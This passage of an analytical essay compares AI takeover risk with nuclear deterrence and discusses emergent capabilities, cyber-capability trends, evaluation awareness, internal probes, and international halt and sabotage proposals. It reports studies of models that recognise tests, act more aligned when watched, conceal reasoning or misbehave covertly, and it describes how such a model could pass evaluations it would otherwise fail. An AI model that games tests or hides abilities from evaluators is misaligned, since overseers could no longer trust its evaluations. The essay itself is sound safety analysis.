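The dispute matters less for safety than it seems to, because the harm from an AI system can also be all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes 19 steps of a 20-step break-in may get none of the data. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the danger may still arrive suddenly, but testers who measure the separate steps will have warning of it.

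### Abrupt skills under a smooth average

Later work found jumps in performance that remained even when the score gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two broad multiple-choice exams at different points in training and compared their results with their training loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. Both the models' accuracy and the probability they gave to the right answer started to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain point.

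*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. Even with a continuous score, their results on longer numbers fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. Chance therefore seems to affect whether a model learns a skill, so it is risky to predict one model's abilities from another of the same size.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a theory that reconciles these jumps with smooth overall progress. In this theory, a model learns a great many small skills, each abruptly, and together they produce a smooth curve. The paper also reports that altering a few attention heads, the components that select which earlier words a model uses, could bring out an ability before it arose in training.

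If a model picks up 1,000 skills, each at a different moment, the average over all of them rises in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, which looks smooth on a graph. If one of those skills is dangerous, nobody can tell from the graph when it will appear.

Textbook accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describe the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that harsh scoring had created many of the early examples, and anyone who reports a jump should check for this. But their reassurance about unpredictable abilities went further than the evidence, because showing afterwards that an improvement was smooth is much easier than predicting it.

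### Scores that jumped in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A system has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, when the best score by an AI model was 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

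Many news reports instead gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent. That figure came from a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even when its extra reasoning was switched off. That was 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

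The size of this effect was already visible in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well once staff let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had not trained a new model. The existing one already had an ability that the official test had not revealed.

A surprising score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a model has unexpectedly gained a dangerous ability. Solving puzzle games is harmless in itself. Learning an unfamiliar environment quickly might help an AI do harm elsewhere, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether it would. A benchmark on which every model starts near zero is also likely to show a dramatic rise sooner or later, and people pay more attention to benchmarks whose scores jump.

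The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack, which is much closer to a dangerous ability. It estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

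The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably handle 16-minute tasks. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours. Getting from 16 minutes to 12 hours would take about 44 months at a doubling every eight months, or about 26 months at a doubling every 4.7 months. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt.

Six tasks are too few to show that the model can reliably do any hacking task that would take a person half a day, and for most of the collection the institute relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks take instead of timing people. The newest models scored too close to perfect for the tasks to measure them well. The institute also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. The institute did not know whether the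 two models were a one-off departure from the trend or the start of a faster one.

It also ran longer exercises that simulate attacks on small company networks. In one exercise with 32 steps, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, these rates would correspond to success on about 96.3 and 98.4 per cent of individual steps. A difference of about two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the number of complete attacks. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain much of the gap between the two models, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in skill can produce a large increase in harm.

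Progress looks steadier on an index that combines many tests, such as the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose more than a hundredfold in the six months to September 2026, while the index stayed close to its trend.

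These results are compatible if a model's progress is the sum of many uneven improvements. The index is the better guide to how fast AI is advancing in general, but it is little help in predicting whether the next model will be able to break into a particular kind of network, because one new skill would barely change it.

### A threshold without an explosion

A government's radars might give false warnings of a nuclear attack, but the government would know at once if a nuclear weapon exploded over one of its cities. AI could become able to overpower humanity without any such clear sign. An AI that had this ability and didn't use it would look much like one that had never had it. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

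The 2026 measurements suggest several ways developers could miss the threshold. A model can improve during further training while keeping its name. After AISI had tested one version of Mythos Preview, a later version completed the institute's 32-step attack six times and became the first model to complete a second, harder exercise. A model can become more capable without further training if someone connects it to better software, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3. The threshold also depends on the defences a model faces and how people use it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defences, and the exercises began after the attacker had got in. A model that is harmless against well-defended systems could become dangerous without changing, for example if someone ran many more copies of it.

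Developers can respond by calculating a margin for error, though it would have to be generous. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 56 per cent between tests held three months apart. A developer could then treat a model as dangerous if 56 per cent growth would bring it to the danger level. If the doubling time fell to two months, the growth between tests would be 183 per cent, and a better harness could add to that.

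Developers would still need to know the level at which AI could take over. Engineers can find the load that breaks a beam by breaking some beams, but nobody can use that method to find this level, and AISI warns that its trends do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Developers have to estimate the level from theory and from weaker attacks, and hope that they have not left out an ability that matters. Nuclear strategy has no close parallel to this uncertainty. Planners did not know how a nuclear war would go, but apart from some intelligence errors, they knew which countries had the weapons to start one.

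### The mock dictator

A model can also hide an ability or a motive by behaving differently in a test. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a co-worker who gets a trial as pretend dictator of a town, the example Barak answered with his series of promotions. If the co-worker ruled a whole country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. In the town, he could only abuse his pretend power in front of people who could still beat him up and refuse him the job. A power-hungry man would see that he should behave well until he was promoted.

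This test has two problems. The man knows people are judging him, and his power in the town really is much smaller. Better acting by the townspeople could solve only the first. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar trick for AI, in which developers persuade a weak system that it could take over and train it not to. They object that such a system would have to be dim enough to fall for fake weapons, whereas the system that matters would see real ones. They add that being told about a weapon is very different from having built one and understanding it in detail.

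The mock dictatorship would still catch bad candidates who are impatient or stupid enough to fail it. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with the bad candidate clever enough to pass, and the test is almost useless for detecting him.

A nuclear weapon cannot recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Castle Bravo surprised the physicists who designed it, but lithium reacts the same way whether or not anyone is taking measurements. Weapons engineers had to consider how physical conditions in a war would differ from those in a test. AI testers also have to consider whether the model identifies its situation as a test, since it might respond differently to exactly the same request in real use.

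The people in RAND's political games are a closer comparison, because they knew that nobody would die. In one game the players used hydrogen bombs almost immediately, and in the other they were as careful as real officials. An AI model that believes it is in a test may also behave well to make a good impression, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 behaved badly for the second reason when it persuaded itself that its real targets were simulated. But RAND's players had no reason to mislead the people who ran the games, who were not deciding whether to give them control of a nuclear arsenal. Developers do use tests to decide whether to release a model and whether to train it further, so a model with goals of its own would have a reason to try to influence the result.

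### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic noticed an early case in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was searching a long text for an odd sentence and wrote that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from, such as whether it seemed to arise from a genuine need. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The 12 models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had several models in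 the study, and the newest model from each did better than its predecessors.

These figures depend on the questions the researchers used, which could change a model's result by up to eight percentage points. Questions that worked well for one model could fail with another. Every model also rated records of Claude's work as more realistic than those of other companies' models, so they were partly recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, if it answers honestly. They did not measure whether models consider this on their own or act on their conclusions.

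An earlier study, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, examined how often a model says unprompted that it is being tested. It followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded success on difficult tasks, none of which were alignment tests. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 had not begun to make the remark everywhere.

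In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI and Apollo reported that this was part of a broader habit they call "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how a situation is graded or monitored instead of about the situation itself. Metagaming increased during o3's training and during more recent training runs. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, which also occurred in tests where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its release, and it increasingly reasoned about the test as training went on. There was no such increase when they told it that a low score would prevent its release.

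They suggest that training may favour this habit because guessing what a grader wants helps a model earn a high score. If so, developers could produce evaluation awareness unintentionally while improving a model at ordinary work. Earlier research cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also found that the ability to recognise tests grows with a model's size. The largest models, which most need testing, would then be the hardest to test, though a steady increase is easier to plan for than a sudden one.

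### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test might not change how a model behaves, and the evidence on this is mixed. Apollo Research reports that models often act more aligned when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed that awareness and less common when they added it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers produced the difference.

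On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. Another 2026 study, by Nayan and colleagues, found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities that varied independently. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes a similar point. The findings may not conflict, because they concern different models and because what a model writes about a test may not drive its behaviour. They do mean that whether a model mentions a test is not enough to show whether it is faking.

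OpenAI and Apollo found this ambiguity in o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs before alignment training to 2.7 per cent with the released model, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Alignment training might have been very successful, or the model might have learned to do the right thing for the grader's sake without writing that down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the difference. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, both metagaming and misaligned actions became more common after the same stage of training. OpenAI warns that training a model not to write such thoughts may only teach it to conceal them.

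Even if a model recognises only some of its tests, testers can need many more runs to judge it. In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, a well-aligned model misbehaves in one run in 1,000 and a badly aligned one in one run in ten, so about 22 clean runs would shift the odds tenfold towards the well-aligned model. If the badly aligned model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in only one run in 100, and the same shift takes about 250 clean runs. If it recognises every test of a certain kind and behaves perfectly in them, no number of clean runs on such tests is enough, just as no number of peacetime tests can reveal a missile fault that appears only in wartime.

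*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model frequently said that it was being tested. The decision was reasonable, but it left the developer with less outside evidence about a model that may have needed it more than most.

One remedy is to build tests from records of real use, which makes them more realistic. This should work well for ordinary misconduct, such as lying about a failed programming task, because the records contain thousands of examples. But this method can't give a system a realistic opportunity to take over, because no record of real use contains one.

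### Reading a model's internal states

A model's behaviour can mislead, so researchers might look inside it instead. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. A "linear probe" detects a particular idea by computing a weighted sum of these numbers. If testers could use a probe to tell when a model believed it was being tested, they would know when to distrust its good behaviour.

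Researchers can also change a model's activations. Hua and colleagues, in a 2025 study that *A Calibrated Instrument* describes, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations during a test made it behave as it did with real users. This is the best evidence that internal methods could help with the mock dictator, because it amounts to making him forget that the townspeople are watching. But the researchers had created the difference in behaviour themselves, so they could check their result against a known answer, which testers can't do with an unfamiliar model.

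Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best stage of each model's calculation, the probe distinguished benchmark prompts from prompts written by real users. It scored above 70 per cent for every model, on a measure where guessing would score 50.

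The models rarely expressed this distinction in words, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to 1,000 test questions contained no suggestion that it was being tested. The probe's reading predicted only weakly whether a model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 for all six models. But when the researchers pushed the activations of three of the models in the direction that the probe associates with tests, those models mentioned tests more often, so the probe had found something that affects what they write.

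These results support looking inside models, since a tester who only read the answers would have missed the distinction almost entirely. But a probe's findings are hard to interpret. Real users and benchmarks ask for different things in different styles, and a model could encode that difference without encoding that it is being tested. At some stages of the calculation, the probe did worse than guessing. Such methods also require access to a model's internals, which rules out most outside researchers when a company keeps its models closed.

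Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection, though they accept in the supplement that a good enough theory of how an AI thinks could let developers predict what state it would enter if it really had the option of taking over. Developers could then try to create a very similar state in the laboratory. But the claim that the two states are alike would depend on the theory, and nobody could test that part of it beforehand.

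This objection is convincing against relying entirely on a probe. It is weaker against using a probe only to discard results when the model shows signs of evaluation awareness. Testers can do that without knowing what the model would do with real power. They only need to know that this particular test can't show it. But if a model recognised nearly every test, they would have almost no usable results left.

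## Preventing a war compared with building a system

Developers who have almost no usable test results can still decide not to run a system. Nuclear strategists mainly aimed for that kind of restraint, because deterrence succeeds if the untested event, a nuclear war, never happens. If AI development continues, though, alignment succeeds only if developers run the untested system and it goes well. This contrast is an inference from the two literatures, but much of the rest of the comparison depends on it.

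### The reasons to go ahead

A mistake in a plan for fighting a nuclear war does no harm if the war never comes. American planners ignored fire damage for decades, and no attack ever exposed the error. A deterrent only has to make an enemy doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. In a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (John Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn argued that even an enemy who was reasonably sure the United States would not rationally retaliate could not be certain, because it might still do so by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation. Uncertainty about nuclear war therefore helped to prevent one, whereas uncertainty about an AI system's goals helps only if it persuades developers to delay running the system.

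Nobody wanted a nuclear war for its own sake. Kahn thought a sane but ruthless leader might one day judge war better than the alternatives, but even that leader would have preferred to get the same result without fighting. Developers do want a very capable AI, because it might cure diseases or make people much richer, and they have to run it to get those benefits.

Nuclear technology had benefits too, but people could enjoy them without a war or even a bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas an AI system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Countries built weapons anyway. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution, counts about 12,300 nuclear warheads in the world and 436 operating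 reactors. Countries could in principle have built all of the reactors and none of the warheads, but the benefits of a superintelligence would come from the same system that people fear.

Suppose that a successful system would bring a benefit *B* and a disaster would cost *L*, both compared with never building it. If the chance of disaster is *p*, building the system is worthwhile on average when

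(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as a success would be good, the limit is 10 per cent. For a nuclear war, *B* is zero or less for almost everyone, so any chance of disaster is too high.

The benefits can also be a reason to wait. In the same example, building the system now at a 10 per cent risk is worth nothing on average. If twenty more years of research would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, building it then would be worth 0.98*B* − 0.02 × 9*B*, or 0.8*B*, minus whatever people lose by waiting. But this assumes nobody else builds it in the meantime.

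Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that rivalry would push governments to accept a chance of losing control above 10 per cent, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than nuclear war. They contrast this with the first atomic test. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton told Oppenheimer that a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

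Rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, coded locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons. They suggest sharing AI safety technology in the same way. The same reasoning applies to AI because a takeover would harm both sides. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a warhead more powerful, a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes the AI more useful to a rival.

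### Every year and every system

Deterrence has to work every year. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of fifty years without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Scouras notes that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, as long as the risk does not decrease. That condition matters just as much for AI, because alignment has to hold for the first dangerous system and for every later one. In the table below, a trial can be either a year of deterrence or a new AI system, and the trials are independent:

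| Risk of failure | No failure in 10 trials | No failure in 50 trials | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every trial | 90% | 61% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving after every 10 trials | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% at every trial | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% at first, halving after every trial | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk halves with every new system, the first one accounts for about half of the total danger, but if the risk stays the same, the first is no more dangerous than the tenth. People can't recover from a failure from the first critical try onward, but most of the danger may come later. The first year wasn't especially dangerous in the nuclear case either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 13 years before the Cuban Missile Crisis.

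Reducing the risk over time therefore matters more than starting with a low risk, and the two cases offer different ways to do it. Governments deterred each other with broadly similar weapons from year to year, so they could apply what they had learned in one crisis to later ones. A new AI system may be much more capable than the last, which makes success with the old one weaker evidence about the new one. But an aligned AI could help to align its successor, while a year of peace doesn't help in any comparable way to prevent war the next year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that controlling AI systems which rapidly improve one another would be a continual process, like keeping a large institution true to its mission, rather than a puzzle researchers solve once.

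Precautions can add new ways to fail. Kahn described asking people to choose between a nuclear force that was invulnerable to attack but carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people chose the second. Their choice was understandable, because if the accident risk recurred every year, the first force would have a 39 per cent chance of causing a war within fifty years. A country deciding whether to use one superintelligence to guard against another would face a similar choice, since its people would come to depend on the guard's alignment too.

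### Whether people could recover

Kahn's *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) reported on a RAND study of what would follow an all-out nuclear war. Kahn accepted that the war would be a catastrophe, and in some ways an unprecedented one, but concluded that it would still be limited, so planning had a purpose even if deterrence failed. Nicoll's *courtship doctrine*, a review of Kahn's work, centers on how enormously possible nuclear wars differ. A war that killed a third of Americans and erased two generations of economic growth would be terrible, but policies that limited the damage to that level would still be better than policies that allowed more.

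Kahn's main historical evidence was the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The Germans occupied an area with about 40 per cent of the country's people and industry and destroyed a third of its wealth, yet by Kahn's account it rebuilt in six years. The economist Jack Hirshleifer reached a similar conclusion in *Economic Recovery* (1965), written for RAND. He expected a period of privation after a nuclear attack but thought the historical record did not justify pessimism about ultimate recovery.

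The Soviet example supports less than Kahn wanted. The Soviet Union lost its wealth over several years, kept a working government and a large unoccupied territory, and received supplies from its allies. After a nuclear war, a country might have none of these advantages. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (available from Atomic Archive), found recovery uncertain. According to the study, even a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances, but they would come disproportionately from the countryside and lack some key industrial and technical skills. Recovery would depend on whether they could organise themselves. The study also assumed that the war would end after one attack. A few more weapons, arriving just as people were restarting the economy, could make matters much worse.

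Kahn also wrote more than twenty years before scientists proposed nuclear winter. The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) argues that a nuclear winter would destroy civilization beyond repair within months or years, too fast for farming to adapt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024) cites a 2022 estimate that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine. If the estimate is right, about three billion people would survive, roughly the world's population when Kahn was writing, but they would lack much of the industry, trade and government that the world had in 1960.

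Scouras agrees that a nuclear war could kill billions and set civilization back by centuries. But he insists that it is a global catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, because he sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. He suspects that some campaigners exaggerate the danger of extinction to strengthen the case for disarmament.

His confidence is hard to reconcile with his own view that analysts can give only a lower bound for the consequences of a nuclear war, because a lower bound can't rule out anything worse. He has good reasons to doubt each proposed way a war could kill everyone, so extinction is unlikely but not impossible. His distinction also depends on what "existential" means. If a war left survivors who could never rebuild, many people would consider humanity's prospects destroyed even though the species lived on.

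Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, make a similar distinction among AI risks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or a war that AI helped to start. They consider an AI takeover different because people could not reverse it. The AI might kill everyone to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals incompatible with human survival.

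An AI takeover might not lead to human extinction, because the AI might care about people a little or find them useful. Ferguson cites the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who thinks people living with a superintelligence would flourish only as long as it allowed them to, as horses do with us. The number of horses on American farms fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974, after engines replaced them. Many horses survive because people like them, but horses have no say in this. Similarly, people who survived a takeover could find out what had gone wrong but be unable to use the knowledge. It is therefore too strong to claim that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, though a takeover would by definition leave nobody able to correct it.

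If only the deaths of people alive today count, the worst case for nuclear war, with five billion killed, is about 60 per cent as bad as the worst case for an AI takeover, with all 8.3 billion killed. Most of the difference between them comes from the loss of future generations, which Scouras includes when he calls the consequences of an existential disaster incalculable. The two cases also call for different preparations. Food stores and shelters could help people after a nuclear war, but almost all useful work on an AI takeover has to be done before it happens.

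Scouras raises the possibility that cutting nuclear arsenals to reduce the damage from a nuclear war could make one more likely, because deterrence depends partly on fear of a holocaust. AI developers could similarly release riskier systems if they believed that better defences would contain any failure.

### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose that no one should attempt the first critical try until the risks are much lower. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI systems. The proposal has four main parts:

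1. a ban on training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and compulsory approval and monitoring above 10²²;
2. inspection of every large collection of AI chips, meaning more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025;
3. a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or inspections less reliable;
4. penalties that start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project.

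The third part is the most controversial, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather do without it. They include it because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, historically by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would need only 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and a developer could then build it without breaking the first rule. A single discovery could make this possible sooner. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

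They admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider the danger of continuing greater, and suggest ending the halt once alignment researchers have a long record of solving problems and broadly agree on methods that work.

That record would have to come from systems that could not take over, so the halt would delay the critical try and perhaps make it safer, but would not replace it. Someone would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough.

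In the meantime, the halt would make the AI problem resemble deterrence. Success would mean that the feared event did not happen, and the agreement would have to hold every year. With a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would again have a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. A breakdown would be less final than a failure of deterrence, though, because a country that started a forbidden project would still need time to finish it, and others might stop it.

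Kahn identified the main weakness of such agreements in 1960. He thought total nuclear disarmament was impractical because it would be "child's play" for a great power to hide hundreds of bombs. The people who write a treaty have to anticipate every method of cheating, while a cheat can keep inventing new ones for as long as the treaty lasts. This argument is weaker for a project that needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a bomb, but it gets stronger as the amount of computation needed shrinks.

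Inspectors would also have to know how much computation is dangerous. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda explains that inspectors can use physics to define a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium largely in advance. No comparable figure exists for AI, because data, training methods and design matter as well as computing power. Scher and colleagues agree that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they chose a low threshold.

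No government has tried anything like the full agreement, but its parts are easier to rehearse than a nuclear war. Countries could start by counting chips, inspecting each other's data centres and checking whether inspectors notice a deliberate violation. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages, partly because the political will for the full version does not exist. A mistake in an early stage would probably be survivable, so the agreement is better suited to trial and error than the system it is meant to delay. Its hardest test would still come only when a government believed that cheating could give it a decisive lead.

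### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary halts would fail because militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt. They also object that treaties mean little without verification and the threat of force. The detailed agreement that Scher and colleagues propose includes both, so this objection applies better to a simple promise to pause.

Hendrycks and colleagues invoke Kahn's phrase "thinking about the unthinkable" and propose a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects devastating retaliation if it attacks. Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally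 bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues claim this situation already exists by default, although governments would have to maintain it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" borrows heavily from the Cold War in its plan for maintaining a standoff between states over AI. Governments would make each step of escalation clear in advance, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They would also agree to limit how well they protect their projects, just as the superpowers limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to preserve their mutual vulnerability. The standoff is supposed to last only until countries can develop AI more safely and openly.

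Hendrycks and colleagues share part of Yudkowsky's concern about testing. They think the greatest danger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and produce ever better AI researchers. People can't repeatedly test its later stages at large scale without risking disaster. They think starting a recursion at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control, and their scheme is meant to prevent anyone from trying it.

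But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, and retaliation might be impossible once a rival's AI project succeeded. Under MAIM, a government would therefore have to recognise a dangerous project and stop it before it succeeded. Panda doubts that an AI breakthrough would be easy to recognise. After American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, analysts still disagreed about what the samples showed, and President Truman seems to have remained sceptical well after 1949.

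To illustrate with invented figures, if a rival has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and then a 90 per cent chance of disabling it, the project still succeeds 19 per cent of the time. With two independent rivals, that falls to 3.6 per cent. But both might miss the project for the same reason, such as a new training method that needs only an ordinary data centre. More rivals would also make it more likely that someone attacks a harmless project by mistake.

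Past cases also give some reason to doubt that states would act. As evidence that fear of a rival's new weapon can make leaders consider drastic measures, Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, shows that covert sabotage can disrupt part of a programme, although Iran was not a superpower that could retaliate in kind.

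MAIM is therefore also untested, and its most important assumptions are about how governments would react under pressure. Spies and hackers could practise parts of it, but a realistic rehearsal would mean attacking another power's most valuable project, with some risk of starting a war. If the halt or MAIM failed, an AI takeover would not necessarily follow, since the new system might be aligned. Alignment is therefore a second line of defence under both schemes, and research on it is worth continuing.

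### Nuclear winter as the better analogy

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is like nuclear winter, whose effects would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, rather than a sudden nuclear war. They point to disruption that has already begun, such as disinformation that makes people distrust one another and algorithms that increase political polarization. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking contributed to some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

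Their analogy is useful for harms that build up across many systems, including a gradual loss of human control that no AI deliberately seeks. People can study such harms and try to correct them as they happen, so success doesn't depend on a single critical try. But slow harms don't rule out a fast takeover. Nuclear winter would follow a sudden event, and the best protection against it is to prevent the war.

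Panda also thinks that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It might spread through armies and economies over many years, more like electricity or aviation than the bomb. This would give people more time to respond, but without one shocking event they might never agree that they needed to. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear controls were a response to the destruction of two cities, and they hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. The roundtable's participants called the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons informative but incomplete, because they judged the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons certain and comparatively well understood, and the risks of AI uncertain and changing. Their description of nuclear weapons is fair for a single explosion on a city, but much less so for a large war, where even the number of people who would starve is disputed.

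Ferguson is more concerned with the race between governments. He compares 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks American companies' lead in models that can break into computers might prompt China to act first, perhaps by taking control of shipping to and from Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He therefore wants the two countries to negotiate limits on AI weapons and to stop the most powerful models from spreading. On this account, trying to build a superintelligence could cause a war before anyone finds out whether it is aligned.

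Ferguson's prediction about Taiwan is speculative, and the American lead in 2026 was much less secure than the atomic monopoly. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months, while the atomic monopoly lasted four years. The agreement he wants may also be hard to reach. He writes that Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on their nuclear forces until they had caught up with the United States. Ferguson thinks China should negotiate sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But Chinese leaders could conclude, as the Soviets did, that an early agreement would make their disadvantage permanent.

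## Expert authority without a track record

A government that halted AI development, or sabotaged a rival's, would be acting on advice from people who have never seen the event they fear. American generals had to put up with similar advice about nuclear war in the early 1960s, often from civilians half their age. When one objected, Enthoven reportedly answered, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

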